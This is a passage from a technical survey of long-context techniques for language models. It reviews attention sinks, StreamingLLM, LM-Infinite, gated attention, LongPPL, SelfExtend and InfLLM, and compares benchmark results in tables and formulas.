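The choice of layers had the largest effect. Accuracy was 81% when all layers could fetch middle tokens, 94% when only layers above the fifth could, 91% when only layers above the sixth could, and 46% when only layers above the eighth could. For this model and task, the seventh and eighth layers therefore seem to do the essential fetching, and letting the lowest layers fetch too reduces accuracy.

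In the main test, Llama-2 with these settings found 81.2% of passkeys, while a baseline that cut the input down to the training length found 44.0%. Han and colleagues' evaluation script generates 1,000 prompts at each of five lengths from 6,144 to 16,384 tokens, and a randomly placed passkey falls within the 4,096 remaining tokens 43% of the time on average. The baseline therefore finds nearly every passkey left in its input. LM-Infinite scored 46%, hardly better than the baseline, when only the layers above the eighth could fetch tokens, which suggests that the mask alone recovers almost nothing from outside the window.

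The added tokens produce the 37-point gain but reduce the savings in memory and computation. To find the five highest logits, a head has to compare its query with every middle key, so those keys must stay in memory and the work per token again grows with the length of the text. The settings were also tuned on passkey retrieval, a task in which a number stands out from repeated sentences.

On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, the advantage was much smaller, with LM-Infinite scoring 31.3 and truncation 30.1. Han and colleagues removed the middle of longer papers to cut them to 6,144 tokens, so the test reached only one and a half times the training length L.

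Other teams tested LM-Infinite as a baseline for their own methods, apparently without the added tokens, and found no such gains. In the LongHeads experiments, where LM-Infinite had found about 10% of passkeys at 32,000 tokens, Lu and colleagues also ran it on 16 tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-document tests. With inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, Llama-2 averaged 25.5 with LM-Infinite and 31.4 with NTK-aware scaling, which keeps the whole text visible. On LongBench's Qasper questions, the scores were 20.8 and 29.6. When they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, LM-Infinite's average stayed at 25.6 while the average with NTK-aware scaling dropped to 27.1, so LM-Infinite was stable, as claimed, but still scored lower.

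Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfLLM*, used a harder benchmark, ∞-Bench, whose texts average 145,000 tokens. They kept 128 starting tokens to cover the instructions at the top of each prompt, which ten tokens would have cut off. These are the results for two models, each with a window as long as its training length:

| Model and method | Passkeys found | Key-value pairs found | Average over seven tasks |
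|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, unmodified | 28.8% | 14.8% | 25.2 |
| Mistral 7B, LM-Infinite | 28.8% | 0.4% | 21.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, unmodified | 8.5% | 6.2% | 18.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, LM-Infinite | 6.8% | 0.2% | 16.0 |

The unmodified models could not handle texts longer than 32,000 and 8,000 tokens, yet LM-Infinite never beat them on these measures. On tasks whose answers lie far back in the text, keeping a model stable over the whole document helped no more than giving it only the part that fit within its limit.

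## September 2023 onwards: why the first tokens cannot be dropped

A month after the LM-Infinite preprint, Xiao and colleagues arrived at nearly the same remedy while working on a practical problem. A chatbot that runs all day cannot let its KV cache grow forever, but when they capped the cache by imposing a sliding window on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, its perplexity on a long book was 5,158. In every model they plotted, perplexity jumped as soon as the text outgrew the cache and the first tokens dropped out.

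StreamingLLM keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens in the cache permanently and slides the window over the rest. With four first tokens and 1,020 recent ones, the cache was the same size as before, but perplexity on the same book was 5.40. Replacing the four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60. Line breaks carry no information about the book's content, so the kept tokens must help because of their position.

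They also varied the number of kept tokens, using 400,000 tokens of books. The cache held 2,048 entries in total, or 4,096 for Llama-2:

| Model | No first tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

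In the table, only Llama-2 fits Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that keeping one or two tokens is not enough and that four generally are. The other three models recover fully with one. The damage from a plain window also varies widely. Falcon and Pythia get worse by half or more but keep working, while MPT and Llama-2 collapse. Keeping one token lowers MPT-7B's perplexity from 460 to 15, which supports the suspicion that this model fails on long texts because its attention to the first token fades.

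### What eviction does to the softmax

Xiao and colleagues plotted the attention of Llama-2 and found that, above the bottom two layers, heads attend heavily to the start of the text, whichever tokens are there. At the 4,096th token, the first token often received more than half of the attention weight. They called tokens like this attention sinks.

Suppose the first token, the sink, has a logit of 8 and the 1,023 other tokens in a window have logits of 0. Since e^8 ≈ 2,981, the sink gets 2,981/(2,981 + 1,023), or 74% of the weight, and each other token gets 0.025%. When the window slides past the sink, an ordinary token with a logit of 0 replaces it, and each of the 1,024 tokens gets 0.098%, 3.9 times what an ordinary token got before. A logit of 8 is realistic, since a first token needs 8.3 to get half of the weight among 4,095 other tokens at 0.

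The effect on the head's output depends on the sink's value vector, which is short. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's keys and values in Llama-3 8B were much shorter than the average of the others. The sink therefore contributes almost nothing to the output, even though it takes most of the weight. Evicting it raises the output from about a quarter of the average of the other values to the whole average, which is 3.9 times as large. This happens in many heads of every layer at once.

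The first token of a text acts as a sink, but once it leaves the sliding window, the oldest remaining token typically does not take over that role. Gu and colleagues found this in Mistral 7B, which has a sliding window by design, and in small models that they trained with one.

A model with a relative encoding can still distinguish the first token because the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same transformation to it in every text, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They placed each token in Llama-2 7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 99.65% developed the extreme internal values typical of sink tokens. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions.

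Recomputing the window works because its oldest token becomes a true first token, which the model then uses as a new sink. The sink depends on the first token being distinct from the others, as texts that repeat a single token show. Gu and colleagues proved that a relative encoding, like no encoding, gives all positions in such a text identical vectors. On ordinary text, 92% of the heads in Llama-2 7B gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The share of such heads was 90% on random tokens and zero on a repeated token.

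### Positions inside the cache

LM-Infinite treats its starting tokens as if they were exactly L positions back. StreamingLLM instead numbers tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7.

The distance ceiling and StreamingLLM hardly differ when the cache is as long as the training length. If Llama-2 is at token 20,000 and keeps the first four tokens and the most recent 4,092, the ceiling places all four first tokens 4,096 places back. StreamingLLM places them 4,095 to 4,092 places back, which preserves their order. Both methods keep the true distances of recent tokens. They differ more when the cache is smaller. With 1,024 entries, StreamingLLM places the first token 1,023 places back, while the ceiling leaves it at 4,096. For MPT-7B, which was trained on 2,048 tokens, a cache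 of 1,024 entries reduces the penalty on the first token in the shallowest ALiBi head to about 4, half of what the ceiling gives.

Renumbering requires some extra computation in a RoPE model. Each time the window slides, the position of every recent token drops by one, so the software stores keys without rotation and rotates the whole cache at every step. LM-Infinite does not need to do this. Xiao and colleagues call their numbering crucial, but they report no experiment without it and did not compare it with a ceiling on distance.

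### Four million tokens, and answers from the cache

In their longest test, Xiao and colleagues joined 100 books and ran ten models from the Llama-2, Falcon, Pythia and MPT families over 4 million tokens. The cache was half the training length, 2,048 entries for Llama-2 and 1,024 for the others. Perplexity stayed stable, apart from fluctuations where one book ended and the next began. Generation was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as recomputing the window at each step, with similar memory use. Like LM-Infinite's run over 200 million tokens, this run tested stability rather than recall of earlier text.

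The question-answering tests come closer to real use. In one, Xiao and colleagues joined multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark into a single stream and had Llama-2 chat models answer each one as it came. On the easier set, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% when given each question alone, 0.1% with a plain window and 91.4% with StreamingLLM. The questions are independent, so the model doesn't need the earlier ones to answer the later ones.

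A second test, StreamEval, requires some memory. It adds lines of information and asks a question every ten lines, always about a line 20 lines back, or 460 tokens. With StreamingLLM, accuracy stayed reasonable as the input approached 120,000 tokens. Xiao and colleagues then moved the answer further back. They used a Llama-2 model that another developer had already extended to 32,000 tokens, and these are the accuracies for four cache sizes:

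| Distance to the answer | 2,048 entries | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.8% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| 1,840 | 75.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| 2,300 | 0% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| 4,600 | 0% | 0% | 62.8% | 46.9% |
| 13,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28.5% |
| 18,400 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy is zero once the answer has left the cache, although stacked layers could in principle pass it on. A larger cache holds more of the text but makes the model worse at finding an answer 460 tokens back. It doesn't always lower perplexity either. For Llama-2 7B, perplexity was 9.73 with 512 entries, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096.

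On questions about long stories, StreamingLLM scored 11.6 when it kept the first four tokens along with recent ones, compared with 18.7 for a baseline that cut the middle out of the input. Keeping the first 1,750 and the most recent 1,750 tokens raised StreamingLLM's score to 18.2, about the same as the baseline.

### A softmax cannot abstain

Xiao and colleagues trace attention sinks to the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are well placed to receive it because every later token can attend to them.

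Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the constraint that attention weights sum to one. They trained models of about 60 million parameters and counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention. With an ordinary softmax, 18.2% of heads did. With a sigmoid, which scores each token separately and lets the weights sum to anything, 0.4% did, and the validation loss was slightly lower, 3.70 against 3.73. When they divided the sigmoid's scores by their total, so that the weights summed to one again, the share was 30.2%. In models with 1 billion parameters, replacing the softmax with a sigmoid reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, although the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

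Gu and colleagues gave every head one extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads, no head kept a sink on the first token, and the loss barely changed. When they instead fixed the extra value to a vector with a large norm, attention went back to the first token. So a sink has to absorb attention weight without adding anything to the output.

A sink usually forms at the first position, but it can form elsewhere. When Gu and colleagues filled the first two positions of every training text with random tokens, the sink formed mainly on the second. Sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps, and they did not appear when there was too little training data.

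### Massive activations

In many models, the token that becomes a sink also carries massive activations, which are values hundreds or thousands of times the usual size in a few coordinates. These may be why the first tokens' vectors occupy a separate region in Han and colleagues' plot. Sun and colleagues traced how the activations form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks turn the first token's fixed starting direction into the huge values, which persist through the layers until blocks near the end cancel them. Before each block, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. In the first token's vector, this leaves all the other coordinates close to zero, so its key is nearly the same whatever the word, and a head can easily learn to match it.

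Massive activations are one way for a sink to form, but there are others. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard design, 46.0% of heads had sinks and the largest activation was 3,818. Rescaling each block's output as well cut the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, but 44.7% of heads still had sinks. With another way of normalising the vectors, the largest activation was only 153, but 61.0% of heads had sinks.

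The order in which massive activations and the attention sink appear also varies between trained models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations arise two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. It concludes that the causal link between the two depends on the architecture, based on experiments that forced the three largest coordinates back to ordinary values throughout each network.

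### Over-mixing

Neither the softmax nor massive activations explain why a model benefits from a head that outputs almost nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that it protects the differences between tokens. Every attention layer averages tokens together, and after many layers, or over a long text, their vectors can become too alike to be useful. They call this over-mixing. To measure it, they ask how much a small change in the input vector of token i alters the vector of token j after R layers, and derive the bound

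$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(R)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{R} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(R)}\,\bar\alpha^{(R-1)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)} .$$

A path goes from token i to token j through the layers, and at each layer it either stays at the same token or hops to a later one. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for that step, summed over the heads, plus a constant if the path stays at the same token. C limits how much any layer can magnify a change. If a sink takes 74% of the weight in every head, hops between ordinary tokens have 26% of the weight they would otherwise have, and a path with three such hops contributes about 1.8% as much. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how changing a word affects those weights.

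The bound grows with the number of layers and heads, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in larger models. Meta's Llama 3.1 family fits this prediction. The first token takes more than 80% of the attention in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Longer training texts should also strengthen sinks. In models of 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent at a training length of 128 tokens and became more common at longer lengths before levelling off.

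Their most direct test gives weaker evidence. They changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the layers when they left out the special token that marks the start of a text. But leaving that token out can break a model in other ways, as their own small models show. When every training text began with the start token, leaving it out at test time removed the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. Models trained without a fixed start token formed a sink on whichever token came first. A recomputed window therefore has to begin with the start token if every training text did.

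Sun and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens but left the first 1,023 positions out of the loss, so the model never had to predict from a short context. The share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1 and the largest activation rose tenfold. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens. They also found sinks about equally common at maximum lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens, which seems to contradict Barbero and colleagues. However, the small models trained on only 5 billion tokens, and sinks grow during training, so the short-context ones may not have trained long enough.

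The models of Sun and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues predicted about as well with few sinks or none, so Barbero and colleagues go too far in considering sinks necessary for learning from long contexts. These models may still need some way of shrinking a head's output.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, trained 2-billion-parameter models with a cap on the activations that support sinks. With a cap of 100 or lower, training diverged. With a cap of 1,000, it finished with a slightly higher loss. But models with an explicit control on each head's output could train with a cap as low as 10.

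### Giving attention somewhere else to go

The simplest change to training is a dedicated sink. Xiao and colleagues trained three models of 160 million parameters. One was ordinary, and one had a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text. The third used a softmax with an extra one in its denominator, which the engineer Evan Miller had proposed:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}} .$$

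The weights can then sum to less than one. The extra one acts like a token with a key and a value of zero, and Xiao and colleagues call it a zero sink. These are the perplexities on a book with a cache of 1,024 entries:

| Model | No first tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

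The learned token works best, since keeping it alone is enough. Training with it did not lower scores on seven short benchmarks, but it made the model more dependent on that token. Dropping it raises perplexity to 1,235, compared with 28 for the ordinary model without its first token. Adding a second learned token brought no benefit, and the model then needed both.

The zero sink helped less, and the formula suggests why. The extra 1 in the denominator acts as a token with a logit of 0, so if the other 1,023 tokens also have logits of 0, it gets only 0.1% of the weight. To give the sink 74%, as in the earlier example, a head would have to lower all 1,023 logits to −8. With a learned sink, the head can use the sink's key to raise one logit instead.

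OpenAI chose a compromise for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Each head has one trainable number in its softmax, which lets the head learn how much attention weight to discard. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account by the first author of StreamingLLM, points out that a sink token's key can match some queries better than others, while OpenAI's number is the same for every query. OpenAI's method takes less computation, though, and needs no change to the training data.

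Gated attention shrinks the output directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a learned gate,

$$\tilde z_i = z_i \odot \sigma(W_g x_i),$$

where x is the current token's vector, W_g a learned matrix and σ the sigmoid function, which gives numbers between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate by coordinate. A gate of 0.26 would do what the sink does in the earlier example. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and compared several gates:

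| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Each coordinate of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| The same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Learned, but ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gate removes the sink only if it can nearly close, differs between heads and depends on the current token. An ordinary sink meets the same conditions, because each head's query determines how much weight goes to it. In the best model, the average gate was 0.116, so the gate suppressed most of the output most of the time. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models. Sinks remained in 4.5% to 6.4% of heads when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token, and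 in more than 40% when the gates did not depend on it.

The gate weakens some parts of the attention output more than others. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared the attention outputs of a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters before and after the gate. Patterns across the tokens that matched the sink's attention weights kept 74% of their strength, while patterns unrelated to the sink kept 95%. Kim and colleagues also showed that the gate weakens the training signal that reaches the sink's value, which may help to stop sinks from building up.

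Removing sinks also seems to help when developers extend the context. Qiu, Wang and colleagues took a gated and an ungated model, trained both on texts of 32,000 tokens, and then stretched them to 128,000 with YaRN. These are the average scores on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests on long texts:

| Model | 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 32,000, after YaRN | 64,000, after YaRN | 128,000, after YaRN |
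|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 79.5 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gated | 79.8 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

The two models score equally at the length they trained on, so sinks do no visible harm there. After YaRN changes the rotation speeds, the ungated model loses more than half its score even at 32,000 tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suspect that the balance between the sink and the other tokens depends on the rotation speeds and cannot adjust without training, but they did not test this. The experiment also doesn't show how a gated model would perform with a plain sliding window. The gated model puts 4.8% of its attention on the first token, compared with 46.7% for the ungated model, so it should lose much less when that token leaves the cache.

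### What open models do

Open models still differ in how they handle sinks, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues found when they compared four of them in January 2026. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary sinks on the first token, along with massive activations. In gpt-oss, the learned numbers acted as the sink instead, and real tokens showed neither sinks nor massive activations. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, had weaker sinks, and its largest activation was only 38.5. Software for running existing models adopted StreamingLLM quickly. Intel added it to its transformer tools in October 2023, Hugging Face to its main library that December, and NVIDIA to TensorRT-LLM in January 2024.

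Models that generate video piece by piece have borrowed the method too. They attend to a sliding window of recent frames, and the picture tends to drift as the video gets longer. Pinning the first frames in the cache to limit this drift is now common, according to *Disen-Forcing* (2026). *StreamErase* (2026) trains a model that removes objects from video using both the pinned frames and the window. *Deep Forcing* (2025) reports that a pretrained video model attends to its early frames as sinks without any such training. But a pinned frame, unlike a line break, has content that can go out of date. *DySink* (2026) finds that fixed early frames become less suitable as a video goes on, and replaces them with past frames that the model retrieves as needed.

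## 2024–2025: from fluent text to using distant tokens

StreamingLLM and LM-Infinite keep a model's perplexity steady on very long texts, but the model cannot answer questions about a passage that has left the window. In 2024 and 2025, researchers measured this limitation more carefully and tried to give trained models access to text outside the window.

### How far perplexity and retrieval diverge

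In their controlled study, Lu and colleagues applied ten extension methods to the same 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. They measured perplexity on books and also ran RULER, the set of retrieval and reasoning tests, with 500 examples per length. These are the results for LM-Infinite, for SelfExtend (a method explained below) and for a model fine-tuned on 32,000-token texts with a dynamic form of NTK-aware scaling:

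| Method | Measure | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Infinite | Perplexity | 6.30 | 6.25 | 6.45 | 6.71 |
| | RULER score | 81.1 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| SelfExtend | Perplexity | 6.32 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.11 |
| | RULER score | 65.0 | 50.7 | 44.0 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Perplexity | 6.32 | 6.09 | 5.92 | 5.79 |
| | RULER score | 86.6 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 59.4 |

Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, LM-Infinite's perplexity rises by 7% while its RULER score falls from 81 to 12. At 32,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model's average loss per token is only 0.15 lower than LM-Infinite's, but its RULER score is almost five times as high.

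Distant text lowers the loss, but only a little. Lu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' loss at each position with that of a Llama-2 model that processed the text in separate 4,000-token pieces. Past the first 4,000 tokens, the fine-tuned models predicted clearly better. At the longest distances, the YaRN model lost this advantage, while the NTK model kept it.

Jin, Han and colleagues (2024) ran a control in *LLM Maybe LongLM* that shows how little perplexity depends on the rest of a book. They cut 16,384-token stretches into blocks of 4,096 tokens and let no information pass between blocks. Llama-2's chat model had a perplexity of 8.86 on these blocks, and 9.14 when the blocks were only 1,024 tokens long. Both scores were lower, and so better, than the 9.27 it had with SelfExtend, the paper's own method, which let it attend to the whole text.

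Mistral 7B's perplexity at 16,384 tokens was 9.13 with SelfExtend and 9.29 with its built-in sliding window of 4,096 tokens. In texts of up to 24,000 tokens, the model found every passkey with SelfExtend, but with the sliding window it found none that lay outside the window. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) likewise found that Llama-2, with its 4,096-token limit, matched the perplexity of models built for long texts.

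### Measuring only the tokens that need distant text

Fang and colleagues used LongEval to locate the problem. In this test, a model must report the number registered under a given name somewhere in a long prompt. Most of the answer is a stock phrase such as "the register content in line … is", which a model can complete from the question alone. Only the number requires the distant text. When they varied the prompt length from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens for two models, perplexity on the numbers tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the other words did not.

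Ordinary texts have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues find the key tokens with a strong evaluator model, in two steps:

1. Keep a token only if its log-probability after the full text is more than 2 higher than after the last 4,096 tokens alone.
2. Drop the token if its log-probability after the full text is still below −2, a probability of about 14%. Such tokens are hard to predict whatever the context.

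On LongEval, the difference in log-probability alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and both criteria together with 98.2%. LongPPL is the perplexity of the tested model on the key tokens only. Since a better model should have a lower perplexity and a higher benchmark score, a good measure has a correlation near −1:

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
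| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

To choose key tokens, LongPPL needs an evaluator model that can already use long texts. Fang and colleagues used a Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model worked almost as well. When each tested model chose its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer distinguished good long-context models from bad ones.

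The same idea improves training. While extending Llama-2 to 32,000 tokens, Fang and colleagues weighted each token's loss by how much more likely the token was given the full text than given only a short context, up to a factor of five. After 200 steps on books, the model scored 46 on LongEval and 49.7 on RULER, compared with 24 and 42.7 after ordinary training. The extra pass over the short context increased the computation needed for training by about 80%.

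*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) overstates the findings of Lu and Fang and their colleagues when it concludes that they re-establish perplexity as an effective measure of long-context ability. Lu and colleagues found a clear correlation between the two only for methods that keep full attention, and Fang and colleagues found one by leaving most tokens out of the perplexity calculation.

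*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues that perplexity itself favours less confident models, especially on long texts, a problem that choosing better tokens does not solve. Suppose that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.99, but gives it only 0.001 in the other ten. Its perplexity on the answers is 2.01. Another model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.6 in 70 cases and 0.4 in 30. Its perplexity is lower, at 1.88, although it is wrong three times as often.

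### SelfExtend: grouping distant tokens

Like position interpolation, SelfExtend avoids distances beyond the training length L, but it uses only whole-number distances and leaves nearby ones unchanged. It requires no training and works as follows:

1. For the most recent w tokens, compute the logits with their true distances.
2. For older tokens, divide the positions of query and key by a group size G and drop the remainder, so that G neighbouring tokens share a position.
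3. Add a constant to the query's position so that the grouped distances begin where the exact ones end.
4. Apply one softmax to all the logits.

For a query at position i and an older key at position j, the distance becomes

$$d' = \left\lfloor \frac{i}{G} \right\rfloor - \left\lfloor \frac{j}{G} \right\rfloor + w - \left\lfloor \frac{w}{G} \right\rfloor .$$

With w = 1,024 and G = 8, a query at position 20,000 uses these distances:

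| Position of the key | True distance | Distance used |
|---|---|---|
| 19,500 | 500 | 500 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 1,146 |
| 10,000 to 10,007 | 10,000 to 9,993 | 2,146 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 3,396 |

SelfExtend keeps distances within the training range up to a length of (L − w)G + w, which is 25,600 tokens for Llama-2. If G is larger than the text, all older tokens share one distance, and SelfExtend works the same way as Su's distance ceiling.

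In practice, the usable length is shorter, because the longest distances are rare in training texts. Jin and colleagues recommend a group size G that keeps the largest distance below L/2. This agrees with Su and Han and colleagues, who found that ordinary tokens work best at no more than half the training length. But a larger G makes positions coarser, so scores rise and then fall as G grows.

SelfExtend also works on ALiBi models. It reduced the perplexity of the chat version of MPT-7B, which was trained on 2,048-token sequences, from 196 to 11.6 at 8,192 tokens. With the settings Jin and colleagues used, the penalty on the first token in the ALiBi head with the shallowest slope falls from 32 to 7, which is within the range seen in training. This fits the explanation that MPT-7B fails because its first tokens lose their attention weight.

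Results on long documents were mixed. When the input limit for Llama-2's chat model rose from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, its score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, rose from 25.4 to 34.3. Its score on identifying the passage that matches a summary fell from 9.8 to 5.8.

Jin and colleagues found that SelfExtend changed almost nothing on short benchmarks. On RULER at 4,000 tokens, however, Lu and colleagues measured 65.0 with SelfExtend and 80.9 without it. Text of that length still fits within the training length, but SelfExtend already makes positions coarser for all tokens more than w back. *SELF* (2025) tries to soften the abrupt change from exact positions to large groups by increasing the group size gradually with distance.

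SelfExtend keeps every token in the softmax, so it does nothing about crowding, and the softmax still has to cover the whole text.

### InfLLM: retrieving blocks into the window

InfLLM, by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, starts from a window with sinks, as in StreamingLLM, and adds a search through the text that has left it. LM-Infinite's optional extension also fetches middle tokens, but one at a time. InfLLM fetches blocks of consecutive tokens:

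1. Keep the first 128 tokens and the most recent 4,096 in the attention computation.
2. When tokens leave the window, store their keys and values in blocks of 128, mostly in ordinary computer memory instead of on the GPU.
3. In each block, pick the four tokens whose keys best matched the queries of the tokens that followed them. These four represent the block.
4. When processing new text, add up the dot products between the new queries and the four representative keys of each block, and load the highest-scoring blocks.
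5. Treat all tokens in the loaded blocks as if they were 4,096 places back, and apply one softmax to everything.

A Mistral model with a training length of 32,000 tokens loaded 96 blocks per step, and a Llama-3 model with a training length of 8,000 loaded 32. Both therefore attended to only about half as many tokens as they had in training, or the same number for Llama-3. These are their results on ∞-Bench, where NTK-aware scaling and SelfExtend stretched the models to 128,000 tokens:

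| Model and method | Passkeys found | Key-value pairs found | Multiple-choice questions | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, unmodified | 28.8% | 14.8% | 44.5% | 25.2 |
| with NTK-aware scaling | 100% | 19.2% | 40.2% | 44.3 |
| with SelfExtend | 100% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 44.8 |
| with InfLLM | 100% | 96.8% | 43.7% | 57.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, unmodified | 8.5% | 6.2% | 44.1% | 18.4 |
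| with NTK-aware scaling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3 |
| with SelfExtend | 100% | 0.2% | 19.7% | 38.0 |
| with InfLLM | 100% | 5.0% | 43.7% | 45.0 |

InfLLM had the best average for both models, but almost all of its advantage over the unmodified models came from finding passkeys, numbers and key-value pairs. It did not improve summaries, and on multiple-choice questions it did slightly worse than the unmodified models, which can't handle the full texts. On open questions, Mistral's score rose from 12.9 to 15.7 and Llama-3's from 15.5 to 19.5.

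The model has to retrieve both while reading and while answering. Without retrieval, InfLLM is StreamingLLM with a different way of counting distances, and Mistral found 0.4% of key-value pairs. Retrieving only while answering raised this to 85.2%, and retrieving throughout raised it to 96.8%. On open questions, the corresponding scores were 11.4, 12.0 and 15.7, so most of the gain there came from connecting distant passages while reading.

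Xiao, Zhang and colleagues hid two passkeys in texts of 64,000 tokens and asked for them in sequence. The model gave the right order in all 50 trials, even though every loaded block was assigned the same distance. They explain that the model processed the later passage after the earlier one and could draw on it, so the later passage's keys and values already contain traces of the order. In another test, Mistral found every passkey in texts of up to about a million tokens.

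The quality of the model's own keys and queries limits the search. With InfLLM, Vicuna, a Llama-based chat model with a training length of 4,000 tokens, went from finding 5% of passkeys to 99%, but its key-value score fell from 1.4% to 0.6%. The key-value task requires the model to distinguish one pair from many like it, while a passkey stands out from repeated filler. A Llama-3 model that another developer had fine-tuned for a million tokens found 23.2% of the pairs with full attention and 55.8% with InfLLM, which suggests that training and retrieval help in different ways.

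### Why a rescaled model behaves like a cropped one

In December 2025, Gelberg and colleagues at Sakana AI and the University of Oxford studied how RoPE models handle distant text when their rotation speeds are rescaled without fine-tuning. On inputs up to twice the training length, a model using YaRN performed almost exactly like one given only the last L tokens, in both retrieval and perplexity.

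Their results for SmolLM, a small open model with a training length of 2,048 tokens, show the same thing. If needles are spread evenly through the text, cropping it to the training length leaves 50% of them when the text is twice that length, 25% at four times and 12.5% at eight times. With YaRN, SmolLM found 48.3%, 25.6% and 12.2%.

Gelberg and colleagues argue that this failure is inevitable for any rescaling method. On a text s times the training length, the method has to slow the pairs that never completed a turn during training by at least a factor of s. Barbero and colleagues had found in Gemma that heads that match tokens by meaning rely mainly on those pairs, so slowing the pairs changes what those heads attend to.

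Slowing the rotation changes the angle more at longer distances. The 47th pair in a Llama-2 head normally turns 8 degrees over 100 tokens and 306 degrees over 4,000. At half speed, it turns 4 and 153 degrees, so a match with a nearby token hardly changes but a match with a distant one is badly misaligned. In a small Qwen model, Gelberg and colleagues found that YaRN barely changed a head that attends by position. In a head that attends by meaning, it moved much of the attention from one token near the needle to another.

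The argument is sound, but their example overstates it. They write that a head with 32 pairs and a base of 10,000 has at least five pairs that don't complete a turn in 32,000 tokens. The number of radians that pair r turns is

$$32{,}000 \times 10{,}000^{-(r-1)/32},$$

which is 4.27 for the 32nd pair, 5.69 for the 31st and 7.59 for the 30th. A full turn is 6.28, so only two pairs fall short. Five would fall short with a training length below about 14,900 tokens.

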